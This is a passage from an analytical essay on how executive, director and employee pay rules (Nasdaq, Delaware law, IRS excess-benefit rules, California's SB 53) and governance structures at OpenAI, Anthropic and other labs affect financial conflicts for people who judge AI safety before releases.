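An independent director can't be an employee or have been one in the past three years. Anyone who received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 consecutive months of that period is also ineligible, not counting board fees and a few other kinds of payment. But under Nasdaq's rules, owning shares doesn't by itself disqualify a director. A committee member who stands to gain or lose a large amount of money on the next release can therefore still qualify, and section 144 then gives the finding of independence weight in court.

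Weiss points out that less conflicted outsiders may also know less than the people inside the company. A compensation committee that wants to reward good safety work has to learn from someone whether the work was good. If the work delayed a launch, the obvious people to ask are the executives responsible for that launch. Nasdaq's rule doesn't bar the chief executive from the committee's discussion of the head of safety's pay.

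A company that breaks these rules must notify Nasdaq and usually gets time to fix the problem. If the company doesn't fix it, Nasdaq can delist its shares. The executive keeps the award unless another rule or a contract requires its return.

A controlled company, in which one person, company or group has more than half the votes for directors, can opt out of several of these rules. It doesn't need a majority of independent directors or an independent compensation committee, and it doesn't have to keep the chief executive out of the room when their pay is decided. It must disclose that it is using the exemption. It must also still put most new equity plans to a shareholder vote, but whoever controls the company can usually carry that vote alone. The exemption therefore removes the recusal rule at companies where an executive, such as a founder, may also control the election of the board.

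### Excess benefits at nonprofits

Nonprofits have no shareholders to object to high pay, so US tax law relies on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to police it. Section 4958 of the tax code applies to public charities such as METR and to some other nonprofits. It covers anyone who could have exercised substantial influence over the organisation at any time in the previous five years, and their close relatives. If such a person receives more than their services are worth, the difference is an excess benefit.

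If a nonprofit evaluator pays its director $900,000 for work worth $700,000, she owes a tax of 25% of the $200,000 excess, or $50,000, and must repay the excess with interest. If she doesn't repay it in time, she owes a further 200% of the excess, or $400,000. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can together owe 10% of the excess, or $20,000, which is also the maximum for one transaction.

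The organisation can create a presumption that the pay is reasonable by taking three steps:

1. A board or committee made up entirely of people without a conflict of interest approves the pay in advance.
2. It obtains and relies on suitable data about pay for comparable work.
3. It records the basis for its decision at the time.

The IRS can still overcome the presumption with strong enough evidence. The director may attend the meeting to answer questions, but she must leave before the debate and the vote.

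The conflict test is unusually thorough. It excludes anyone who works under the director's control, anyone whose own pay needs her approval, and anyone who expects her to approve a benefit for them in return. The reason for these exclusions is that power over someone's pay can distort that person's judgement. But they apply only when subordinates would judge their boss's pay, so they don't stop the boss from setting the pay of an evaluator whose findings she dislikes.

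Data on comparable pay can also push pay up. The regulations allow comparisons with for-profit companies, so a nonprofit that competes with AI labs for staff could use the labs' pay to justify its own. Pay at a for-profit lab normally falls outside section 4958. It can be covered if a nonprofit controls the lab and uses it to provide the benefit, but control of a stock corporation means owning more than half the stock by vote or value.

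### The gap below the executives

Ines's manager falls outside all these rules. The Delaware Code simply gives a corporation the power to pay its officers and agents "suitable compensation". Section 144 applies when a director or officer is on the other side of a deal or has a financial interest in it. Ines is neither a director nor an officer, and her manager has no financial interest in her grant. Any gain he makes from the launch through his shares doesn't count, because other shareholders gain too.

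A senior title doesn't necessarily change this. Under Delaware law, a company's bylaws or a board resolution determines who its officers are, so a "head of safety" may not be an officer. Nasdaq's test is different and includes people who run a principal function or make policy for the company. The table shows which decisions the rules cover at a listed Delaware lab that doesn't use the controlled-company exemption.

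| Pay decision | Main check | Who must stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's RSUs | Independent committee | The chief executive |
| Outside directors' awards | Shareholder vote or proof of fairness | Nobody |
| Award to a head of safety who is an executive officer | Independent committee | Nobody outside the committee by name |
| Award to a head of safety who is not | Company policy | Nobody |
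| Ines's retention award | Company policy | Nobody |

Delaware law lets a board authorize an executive to grant options or shares to staff, within limits on the number, the period and the minimum price. The executive can't use this authority to make a grant to himself, but the rule doesn't stop him from rewarding an evaluator who cleared a model and passing over one who didn't.

A manager who used pay to suppress a truthful warning might breach the duty of loyalty that employees owe their employer. But the claim would belong to the company, which would have to take action against a manager for speeding up its own product. Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Ines could potentially report concerns to such a committee without going through her manager, but it would protect her pay only if the company also gave it a say over her rating and awards.

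### What California's SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, leaves managers in charge of pay but forbids them in certain cases from using it to retaliate against employees. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its special protections cover only staff who work on the most serious risks, so Ines would probably qualify.

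The law protects her whether she reports to the authorities, to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. But she needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's safety and transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A report that a model could help design a biological weapon might meet that standard, but a recommendation to delay because the tests were incomplete might not, even though it could cost the lab just as much.

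If Ines sues, she must first show that her report probably contributed to the action against her. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps her when the reason for a bad rating is unclear, because the lab has the heavier burden of explaining it. A court can also order the lab to stop the action while the case continues, and can award her legal fees if she wins.

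SB 53 doesn't list the kinds of pay whose loss counts as retaliation. In other California retaliation cases, courts have asked whether an action materially affected the terms of employment, and losing equity through dismissal should meet that test easily. If the lab fired Ines in month 24 for a protected report, she could claim the $480,000 paper gain on her unvested options as part of her loss, although a court might value them differently. If she resigned in protest, her claim would be much weaker. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court held that an employee who chose to leave before his restricted stock vested had not earned it. Ines would probably have to show that the lab had made her position intolerable.

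A withheld retention award could count too, but Ines would need evidence that she would otherwise have received it. A draft proposal that her manager withdrew after her report would be strong evidence, as would awards to similar colleagues who raised no objections. If the lab had never considered her for an award, she might struggle to show that she had lost anything, even though the burden of proof favours her.

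SB 53 gives a safety employee no remedy if her own advice lowers the value of her shares, as it may, because nobody has retaliated against her. The law does not protect the six METR employees working inside Anthropic at all, because it covers only a developer's employees and they work for METR.

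## What AI developers' governing documents provide

A lab can adopt stricter rules than the law requires, as OpenAI did in March 2019. OpenAI had been a nonprofit until then, when it set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could give investors and employees a share of its profits. The nonprofit's board stayed in control. OpenAI (2019) announced that only a minority of the board's directors could hold financial stakes in the company at any one time. It also said that only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any decision about payouts to investors and employees.

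### How far OpenAI's 2019 rule went

Three of the board's eight members worked for the company: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. A minority of eight is at most three, so if all three employees had held stakes, none of the five outside directors could have held one, and those five would have made every decision that the rule covered.

OpenAI's rule barred directors with a financial stake from voting on decisions where profit and the mission conflicted. Delaware law is much looser and doesn't usually treat share ownership as a conflict. Under OpenAI's rule, only directors without stakes could have decided whether to delay a profitable model that might be dangerous, because investors and employees would gain from a release while the mission might call for a delay. The conflict would have been even clearer in a vote on merging with an organisation that shared OpenAI's values, which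 OpenAI said it was willing to do even if its investors then received nothing.

The rule therefore applied recusal to product-linked pay. Recusal is usually impractical for such pay because a lab can't exclude everyone who owns equity, but it was practical here because the limit on stakes guaranteed that most directors could still vote. No such limit applied to the staff. OpenAI LP had about 100 employees, and safety was one of its three main areas of work. A safety researcher with a stake could still assess a model, and a manager with a stake could still set that researcher's pay. Even at board level, it's unclear whether the rule covered decisions about the size of each employee's stake, because "payouts" most naturally means distributions of profit.

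OpenAI's announcement didn't define what counted as a stake. Two outside directors had indirect ties to possible stakes. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation was an investor, and Holden Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and could have received a stake as an employee. Both men could have voted on payouts if only personal holdings counted, but not if the rule also covered holdings of spouses and directors' foundations. The announcement also didn't specify who would decide whether a vote involved a conflict.

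OpenAI also limited the size of the stakes. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It negotiated the cap separately with each investor and employee. A cap weakens the incentive to take risks only for people who are close to reaching it. An investor whose $1 million had grown to $10 million could still gain another $90 million from successful releases before reaching the $100 million cap.

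The announcement is reasonably good evidence of what OpenAI promised. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, notes that the company reproduced passages from its operating agreement, the contract that bound its investors and employees. The passages covered the mission's priority and the nonprofit's control. OpenAI only summarized the voting rule, so outsiders couldn't check its exact wording or how easily the board could change it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* presents the 2019 safeguards as part of a bargain that let OpenAI raise more capital than donors would give while keeping its charitable purpose first.

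The 2019 rule could keep a director with a stake from voting, but that may not have been enough to keep that bargain. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift towards maximising profit even though both restrict their shareholders' power. It attributes this to "superstakeholders", people and companies with large stakes in a lab's future profits who can put pressure on it without controlling the board. Events at OpenAI in November 2023 fit this argument. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The rule didn't cover pressure from employees, who had a planned share sale at risk, although many had other reasons to support Altman.

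### What replaced the rule in 2025

OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might change its arrangements as the world changed. In October 2025 it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, the old structure seemed to make investors nervous, and SoftBank had made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a change of this kind.

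Ending the caps shifted future profits from the nonprofit to investors and employees, since a cap can only reduce what the holder of a capped stake receives. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi, a critic of the move, roughly estimates the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion but leaves the full calculation to others. If the 2019 rule was still in force, only directors without stakes could vote on decisions like the recapitalisation.

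The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, obtained several concessions before allowing the change. The foundation appoints all the company's directors, and a safety and security committee can veto the release of any model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns.

Under these terms, a director who owns shares may vote on a dangerous release but must disregard the shares' value, whereas the 2019 rule would have barred that director from voting. The new duty is hard to check because a director can sincerely believe that the profitable choice also serves the mission. OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly committed to keeping the old voting rule at the new company, and without such a commitment, Delaware's looser standard applies. The committee's veto is an improvement, however,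 because the 2019 announcement gave no separate body the power to stop a release.

The foundation's power to appoint directors is a weaker check than it sounds, because the two boards had almost the same members when the change took effect. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's eight-member board. If the company's directors had asked the foundation to approve new equity for them, and everyone who stood to receive shares had stayed out of the decision, Kolter would have had to decide alone.

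The attorneys general also let the company decide which directors were independent, as long as it excluded employees and managers. Adam D'Angelo, who has been on OpenAI's board since before the 2019 rule, counted as independent although he runs a business that buys from OpenAI or stands to gain from its commercial success. The 2019 rule wouldn't have covered that interest either, because it isn't a stake in OpenAI itself.

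In September 2024, OpenAI also named D'Angelo to the safety committee under Kolter, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Little is public about what the four earn from OpenAI or whether they own any of it. The company is private, so it doesn't have to publish its directors' pay and holdings as Anthropic now does. The foundation's annual tax return must report what it pays each director, but it doesn't have to list the shares that a director owns. An outsider therefore can't tell whether someone with a veto over OpenAI's next model would lose money by blocking it.

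### Anthropic's committees

Anthropic has published much more. It filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and revised it several times. The last revision, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 17 November, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declared the statement effective the next day. Investors can sue over material errors in a registration statement, so it is better evidence of awards and fees than a company announcement, but it is no better evidence of how a committee will behave when a safety finding threatens a launch.

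Vas Narasimhan, who chairs the compensation committee, joined the board in April 2026, two months after it approved the Amodeis' latest equity awards. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, are the only members of the safety and risk committee, so nobody can break a tie. If Narasimhan recused himself from a discussion because it affected pay decisions he had made, Liddell would be the only member left. This makes the conflict between his two roles harder to manage through recusal than it would be on a committee of five.

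KSL reports that Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. Anthropic uses this status to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise consist of independent directors. Nominating committees usually propose board candidates, so an executive who receives equity can help choose people who will later vote on her equity. The trust limits her influence because it has the final say over most seats.

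The same exemption covers the compensation committee. Its chair, Narasimhan, isn't an Anthropic employee, but Anthropic could appoint an employee instead without breaching Nasdaq's requirements.

### How Anthropic pays its directors and trustees

Anthropic had no formal policy on outside directors' pay until September 2026, according to Financial Express. The new policy was due to take effect the day before the registration statement did, which was 17 November. An outside director who chairs no committee receives $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, $325,000 a year in stock awards, so stock will make up about three-quarters of that director's total pay.

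The policy makes no reported exception for the safety and risk committee, so its members will be paid mainly in shares of the company whose risks they oversee. At the offer price of $83, a year's award would be about 3,900 shares, and a 10% fall would cost a director $32,500. That loss would probably matter little to the chief executive of Novartis, but the potential loss would grow with each year's award. Anthropic could avoid the problem cheaply by paying both members the same amount in cash, which would cost $650,000 a year.

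Anthropic pays its trustees $400,000 in cash, which is close to a director's $425,000 but doesn't depend on the share price. That salary can still give a trustee a financial reason to keep the job.

The table compares how much the trustees and people further inside the company would each lose on one equity award if the share price fell by 10% from $83.

| Role | Annual cash pay | Equity award | Loss on that award |
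|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | $400,000 | None | $0 |
| Outside director | $100,000 | $325,000 in stock a year from 2027 | $32,500 |
| Finance chief | $1.25 million | 1,862,140 RSUs, February 2026 | $15.5 million |
| Chief executive | $700,000 at the end of 2025 | 2,374,010 RSUs, February 2026 | $19.7 million |

### What the trust can do about pay

The trustees' independence matters less for pay because they have no vote on it. Anthropic gives the trust a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of directors but generally carries no other voting rights, so the trust can't vote on an equity plan when shareholders do. It also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

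To change how the lab pays Ines, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to change the policy, or replace them with people who would. Removing directors is a drastic response to one withheld retention award, and the trustees might never hear about the award. The threat of removal is more useful against a serious pattern, such as a board that keeps rewarding executives who ignore safety findings. The co-founders and employees also have some power to overrule the trust through their own classes of shares.

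The trustees' expertise affects how well they could use this influence. Anthropic says it wants trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, comes from global health. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs joined in October 2026. Kahn expects the listing to put more pressure on Anthropic's governance structure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he's right, the trust may be better at spotting an improper award than at judging whether an evaluator's warning deserved an award.

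### The executives' awards

Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei's pay for 2025 was $17.96 million, including $13.29 million in RSUs and options. Most of the rest paid for his security. Daniela Amodei received $16.41 million, with the same salary and equity. On 12 June 2025, each received 1,717,000 RSUs, and three days later Dario's salary rose from $600,000 to $700,000. The options they received that year had an exercise price of $2.38 and vested monthly until December.

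These RSUs had the same two vesting conditions as most of Anthropic's: service and an effective registration statement. Neither depends on the company's safety record. One-twelfth of each sibling's RSUs met the service condition on 20 February 2026, and more were due to meet it every quarter. If the instalments were equal, each sibling had met the condition for 429,250 RSUs by mid-November, which were worth $35.6 million at the offer price. They couldn't vest until the SEC declared the registration statement effective, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had done.

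Krishna Rao, the finance chief, had a similar interest. He received no new equity in 2025, but the RSUs he received in February 2026 also depended on the registration statement and were worth $154.6 million at $83 a share. Sharma wants finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay. If Rao had done this in the months before the listing, the delay he modelled would also have delayed his own RSUs.

Recusal can address only a small part of these conflicts. Dario Amodei's February 2026 award was about 1% of the 245.3 million shares that Financial Express, citing Anthropic's revised prospectus, lists for him. Even if he took no part in setting that award and a fully independent committee chose the amount, a 10% fall in the share price would still cost him about $2 billion on his other shares. Most of his financial interest in a release comes from having co-founded the company, which a compensation committee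 can't change.

Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The officer and the chief executive jointly make the final decision on risk. Kaplan is also a co-founder, with about 242.4 million shares. He and the chief executive, another co-founder, would each lose about $2 billion if a delay cut the share price by a tenth. Requiring both to sign off can catch a mistake that one would miss, but their financial stakes are nearly identical. An officer without shares would bring different incentives as well as a second opinion.

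### Severance and family ties

If Anthropic dismisses Rao without cause, or if he resigns for "good reason", his contract gives him extra vesting, 12 months' salary and payments for health coverage. American executive contracts usually define "good reason" as a serious cut in pay or authority, or a forced relocation.

If Ines's manager responded to a critical finding by taking her off evaluations and giving her minor tasks, a clause like Rao's would let her resign and keep some of her unvested equity without having to prove in court that her position had become intolerable. Anthropic gives this kind of protection to executives, who have far more power than Ines to resist pressure. For safety staff, the lab could also define good reason to include being removed from an evaluation after raising a safety concern.

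Rao's unvested options can also vest early in some circumstances if control of Anthropic changes hands. The company valued this term at about $134 million at the end of 2025. Many of those options have vested since, but the rest would be worth more than $400 million at the offer price. The chance of early vesting could affect his view of a merger, including one that might slow a race between labs.

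The SEC's related-person rules also require a listed company to disclose most transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a large shareholder or an immediate relative of any of them has a material interest, and to describe its policy for reviewing such transactions. The company doesn't have to disclose executives' pay again under these rules if it has already reported that pay in full.

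These rules cover an ordinary safety employee's pay only if the employee has a relative in a senior position. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on safety policy. If his pay exceeds the threshold, Anthropic has to disclose it in the filing as a related-person transaction. This disclosure helps outsiders judge whether the company favours a relative, but not whether it rewards favourable safety findings.

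### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has a compensation committee of outside directors that sets senior executives' pay. Part of the award it made to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, in 2022 depended on how Alphabet's shareholder return compared with that of other large companies. A delay at Google that let competitors move ahead could therefore reduce his award more than an industry-wide pause in AI development.

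At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and has received no new equity for years, so he has almost no conflict over his own pay. But his very large block of shares gives him a strong interest in Meta's releases, and his majority of the votes lets him choose the directors who oversee them.

SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). It now has to disclose its top executives' pay, but those disclosures won't normally include xAI's evaluators. SpaceX is also known mostly for rockets and satellites, so a delay to one model might move its shares less than a similar delay would move Anthropic's.

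### Pay rules for safety staff

None of these five companies appears to have published a rule that sets safety staff's pay differently from other employees'. Their public documents don't provide for paying evaluators cash in place of equity, keeping product managers out of evaluators' pay reviews, or protecting evaluators' unvested shares after a critical finding. Securities law requires detailed pay disclosure only for directors and a handful of top executives, so it doesn't push companies to publish such rules.

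A company may still have an internal policy, or negotiate special terms with individual researchers. But an unpublished policy is easier to withdraw, and employees can't compare their treatment with it unless the company shares it with them. If Ines's lab had promised publicly that a committee outside the product team would decide her retention award, she could at least object when her manager decided it himself.

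## How proxies, trusts and founder companies affect votes on pay

A published pay rule protects Ines only until the people with the power to change it do so. Shareholders have some of that power, but they can authorise someone else to vote for them, pool their votes with other people's, or own shares with no vote. An executive can therefore leave the room while the board discusses his pay and still control the shareholder vote that makes the award possible.

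### Proxies, voting trusts and voting agreements

A proxy is the authority to cast another person's vote. Most shareholders in listed companies use one because few attend the annual meeting. They fill in a form that authorises people chosen by the board, often executives, to vote on their behalf. Those people must follow any instructions on the form. If a shareholder signs the form without marking a choice, the people authorised to vote normally follow the board's recommendation, even on whether to create more shares for executives' awards.

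Directors of a Delaware corporation can't vote by proxy, because the company is entitled to each director's own judgement, whereas shareholders may generally vote as they like. A director who recuses himself from a vote on his own RSUs therefore can't have a colleague vote for him. A board can act without meeting only if every director signs a consent, including the one who should be recused. If the board wants him to recuse himself, it has to meet or leave the decision to a committee.

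A shareholder can usually cancel a proxy at any time, for example by giving a later one. Under Delaware law, a proxy also lapses after three years unless it sets a longer period. An irrevocable proxy must state that it is irrevocable, and its holder must have a sufficient interest in the shares or in the company generally. A lender who has taken the shares as security has such an interest. In *Haft v. Haft* (1995), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a chief executive's interest in his own position was enough. The interest that makes a proxy irrevocable can therefore also bias its holder in a vote on executives' pay.

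An irrevocable proxy doesn't always bind later owners of the shares. In *Daniel v. Hawkins* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court held that an irrevocable proxy didn't bind them because its wording didn't clearly cover them.

In a voting trust, shareholders transfer legal title to their shares to a trustee, who votes them under a written agreement, but they keep the economic benefit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a voting trust in this sense, because it votes its own special share rather than shares that others have transferred to it.

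Shareholders who sign a voting agreement keep their shares but promise to vote them in a particular way. This promise can be hard to enforce. In *Ringling Bros. v. Ringling* (1947), two of a circus company's three shareholders had agreed to vote together and to follow an arbitrator if they disagreed. One of them defied the arbitrator. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to count her votes, but it didn't count them as the arbitrator had directed either, because the agreement gave nobody a proxy to cast them. To avoid this problem, voting agreements often include an irrevocable proxy.

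### When the proxy holder has the same conflict

Suppose the chief executive of Ines's lab has 20% of the votes, and shareholders are about to vote on a plan that would give him new options. To avoid a conflict of interest, he gives someone else a proxy to cast his votes. If he chooses the finance chief, who expects options from the same plan, the proxy holder has the same reason to approve it. An outside director might gain nothing from the plan but owe her seat to the chief executive, who could use his 20% against her at the next election. A lawyer with no stake in the company would probably vote as the chief executive wished.

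A proxy removes the conflict if its holder must vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If they vote 30% for and 70% against a pay plan, the holder splits the chief executive's 20% the same way, and the result doesn't change. This has almost the same effect as excluding his shares, except that they still count towards the quorum.

Proxies can also give an interested party more votes. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei has irrevocable proxies over 4,621,120 Anthropic shares, worth about $384 million at the offer price. The shares belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Amodei votes the shares, and a fund that disliked his pay couldn't simply withdraw its proxy. A gift to charity can therefore end the giver's financial interest in shares while leaving an executive with the votes. These shares are unlikely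 to decide a vote, though, because they make up less than 0.1% of Anthropic's Class A stock, the class it sold to the public.

### Proxies from employees

A private company can require employees to grant a proxy over their shares as a condition of receiving equity. If Ines's option agreement required this, she would lose her vote on every share she bought by exercising her options. A chief executive who held the proxy could vote her shares for an equity plan that favoured him, while she would still lose money whenever the share price fell.

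Founders have used proxies to control companies before. When Facebook, now Meta, filed to go public in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg owned about 28% of the shares but controlled about 57% of the votes, roughly half of them through proxies from other shareholders.

No AI lab appears to have published an equity agreement that requires employees to give a proxy to the company or its chief executive. There is some evidence against a large arrangement of this kind at Anthropic. Under SEC rules, a person's disclosed holding includes shares they can vote on behalf of others. Financial Express' breakdown of Dario Amodei's 245,259,100 shares lists only his own holdings, including options and RSUs, and shares he can vote under proxies from donor-advised funds. It includes no proxies from employees, although employees could have given proxies to other officers. OpenAI is private and doesn't have to publish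 its employees' agreements.

### One-at-a-time recusal

Directors who all expect awards can take turns leaving the room, so that each misses the vote on their own award but votes on their colleagues'. This satisfies a rule against voting on one's own pay, but it is a poor safeguard when the awards match.

In a hypothetical private lab, the board consists of one outsider and three founders who each own 10% of the company. Each founder is due an award worth $9 million. An award to one founder costs each of the others about $900,000, because it dilutes their shares, and on that basis alone they might vote against it. But if all three awards pass, each founder receives $9 million and bears 10% of the $27 million cost, for a net gain of $6.3 million. The founders don't need an explicit deal, since each knows that the others will soon vote on the same award for them. Each award passes by two votes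 to one, with the outsider opposed and the recipient not voting.

Having each recipient sit out only the vote on their own award is more useful when the awards differ and the board considers them months apart. The recipient can't argue for a larger sum, and colleagues may know the quality of the work better than an outsider would. When awards are similar and come up together, a board should treat them as one decision and keep every recipient out of all the votes. The Delaware Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Investors Bancorp*.

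There is no public account of who left the room when Anthropic's board approved matching RSUs for the Amodei siblings in February 2026. If each sibling had left only for the vote on their own award, each could have voted on the other's identical award.

The holdings that Anthropic disclosed for all seven co-founders each include 2,185,400 options and 639,500 RSUs, according to Financial Express. A founder who votes to improve a colleague's terms can therefore reasonably expect the same improvement. Equal awards don't prove that anyone traded votes, and they are a natural way for co-founders to avoid arguments about who deserves more.

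### Anthropic's Founder LLC

The co-founders also vote together through Founder LLC, which owns Anthropic's only Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including equity plans, and has no economic value. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that its number of votes isn't fixed. If Class A holders have *A* votes, the Class F share has

(0.501 ÷ 0.499) × *A* ≈ 1.004*A*.

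If there were 7 billion Class A votes, the Class F share would have about 7.03 billion. If Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares to employees, the Class F share would also gain about a billion votes. Founders who approve a large equity plan normally risk diluting their control as well as their wealth, but at Anthropic they would dilute only their wealth and the votes on their own Class A shares.

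Each of the seven has one vote on how the LLC casts the Class F share. A majority decides most matters, though some need a larger majority. Libnanews reports that if there is no majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes, subject to a quorum. The founders can vote their own Class A shares however they like.

The reported terms do not require members to stay out of votes on their own pay. Five members work at a company led by the other two, the Amodei siblings. Those five would therefore vote on the siblings' pay while their own pay and careers partly depend on the siblings.

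A founder can lose their place in the LLC by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being dismissed from the LLC for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which draws on a draft of the filing. Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could therefore lose his vote in the LLC if he sold most of his shares to reduce his financial interest in a release.

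Anthropic argues that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They are to hold a majority of votes through Founder LLC, which spreads control more widely than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds concentrated power, according to The Straits Times. This could also help safety staff, because outside investors may prefer pay that rewards growth, and the founders could outvote them to pay evaluators in cash. But Anthropic warns investors that the interests of Founder LLC and its members may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report.

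Palantir, a data-analysis company, has a related arrangement. Its three founders direct special shares in a voting trust that can bring their combined vote to just under 50%. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Anthropic copied Palantir's approach. Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies. Both claims can be true because Palantir, unlike Anthropic, has no independent trust that elects most of its board.

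If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Founder LLC loses its power and Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders would then decide general matters, including equity plans, alone. They would still find it hard to punish directors over pay, because the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, as Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. Only about a third of the directors would finish their terms in any one year.

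Class N shares have the same economic value as Class A shares but generally carry no vote, and they usually convert to Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer. thezvi reports that Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, so they generally can't vote on pay. Both companies sell Anthropic huge amounts of computing power, which is a good reason to limit their influence over it. But neither would receive an executive's award, and both have enough at stake to study one closely. Without their votes, opposition to an excessive award would have to come from other shareholders.

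### Four founders against everyone else

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven members can direct the Class F share. In a hypothetical vote, Anthropic's board proposes an equity plan that would give each co-founder new RSUs. Four co-founders support it. The other three and every other Class A holder oppose it, although those three would also benefit.

Each founder's own Class A shares carry about 1.6% of the total vote. The four supporters have 6.4%, the other three founders have 4.8%, and the remaining Class A holders have 38.7%. The table shows the result under the reported rules, the result if one supporter stayed out of the vote entirely, and the result if only disinterested holders voted.

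| Who votes | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with four founders directing Class F | 56.5% | 43.5% | Passes |
| Everyone except one supporter | About 10% | About 90% | Fails |
| Disinterested holders only | 0% | 100% | Fails |

A single recusal reverses the outcome because it leaves the LLC split three to three. When the LLC has no majority, the Class F share follows the Class A vote, which is overwhelmingly against the plan. Anthropic could handle conflicts over pay the same way. If the LLC agreement required every member who stood to benefit to recuse themselves, the Class F share could follow the other shareholders' votes.

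If the plan needed approval from disinterested holders, a few large funds might use their votes to demand concessions, since in the example holders with just over 19% of the total vote could block it. It would also be difficult to decide who counted as disinterested. If the plan covered ordinary employees, a strict rule would also exclude thousands of shareholders who expected to benefit from it. A separate vote on the founders' awards would avoid this.

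The founders' control of the shareholder vote doesn't let them pay themselves directly, because the board normally proposes a plan and the compensation committee decides who receives awards under it. Financial Express reports that this committee consists entirely of independent directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven members, and these four, whom the founders didn't elect, could refuse to propose the plan. Founder LLC's direct influence is strongest over the other three seats, two of which the Amodeis hold.

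### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, according to thezvi's reading of the company's registration statement. The employees vote on this through Class E shares, which Anthropic issues to staff other than the co-founders. These shares have no economic value and expire when the Class F share does.

The founders apparently can't override the trust alone, so the employees act as a check on them. Business Standard relays an earlier report that employees' shares would serve as tie-breakers on some matters. NDTV Profit and Financial Express describe those matters only as limited, and neither gives the majority needed for an override. Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The founders would need far less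 support from staff if a bare majority of Class E votes were enough than if the threshold were three-quarters.

A vote to override the trust could in effect be a vote on pay. If directors elected by the trust switched evaluators' pay from equity to cash and reduced the founders' future awards, the founders would lose equity, and evaluators who expected the shares to rise might also object. Together they could try to weaken the trust. OpenAI staff had no such formal vote in November 2023, when they threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman.

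According to thezvi, Anthropic allocates Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. An evaluator who has pledged nothing may therefore have little or no say, and far less than a salesperson with a large pledge. This allocation favours people who have promised to give away some of their gains, but the largest pledges tend to come from people with the largest holdings, who may still keep a substantial stake. Employees could also feel pressure to support the founders if the managers who influence their pay could find out how they voted.

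### Elon Musk's Tesla awards

The best-known test of whether excluding an interested shareholder's votes solves the problem is Tesla's 2018 pay award to Elon Musk, its chief executive. In January that year the board approved options that could be worth as much as $55.8 billion, vesting in 12 stages as the company's market value rose from $100 billion to $650 billion and it met targets for revenue or profit. Musk and his brother Kimbal, who was also a director, recused themselves from the board's vote. Tesla then put the award to a shareholder vote and excluded the brothers' shares from the count. About 73% of the remaining votes were in favour.

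Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued over Elon Musk's pay award. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (January 2024), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled it. She found that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of the deal, although he had only 21.9% of the votes. He had strongly influenced the timing and terms, and the directors who negotiated with him included longtime friends and business associates. His recusal from the final vote therefore came too late to make the process independent.

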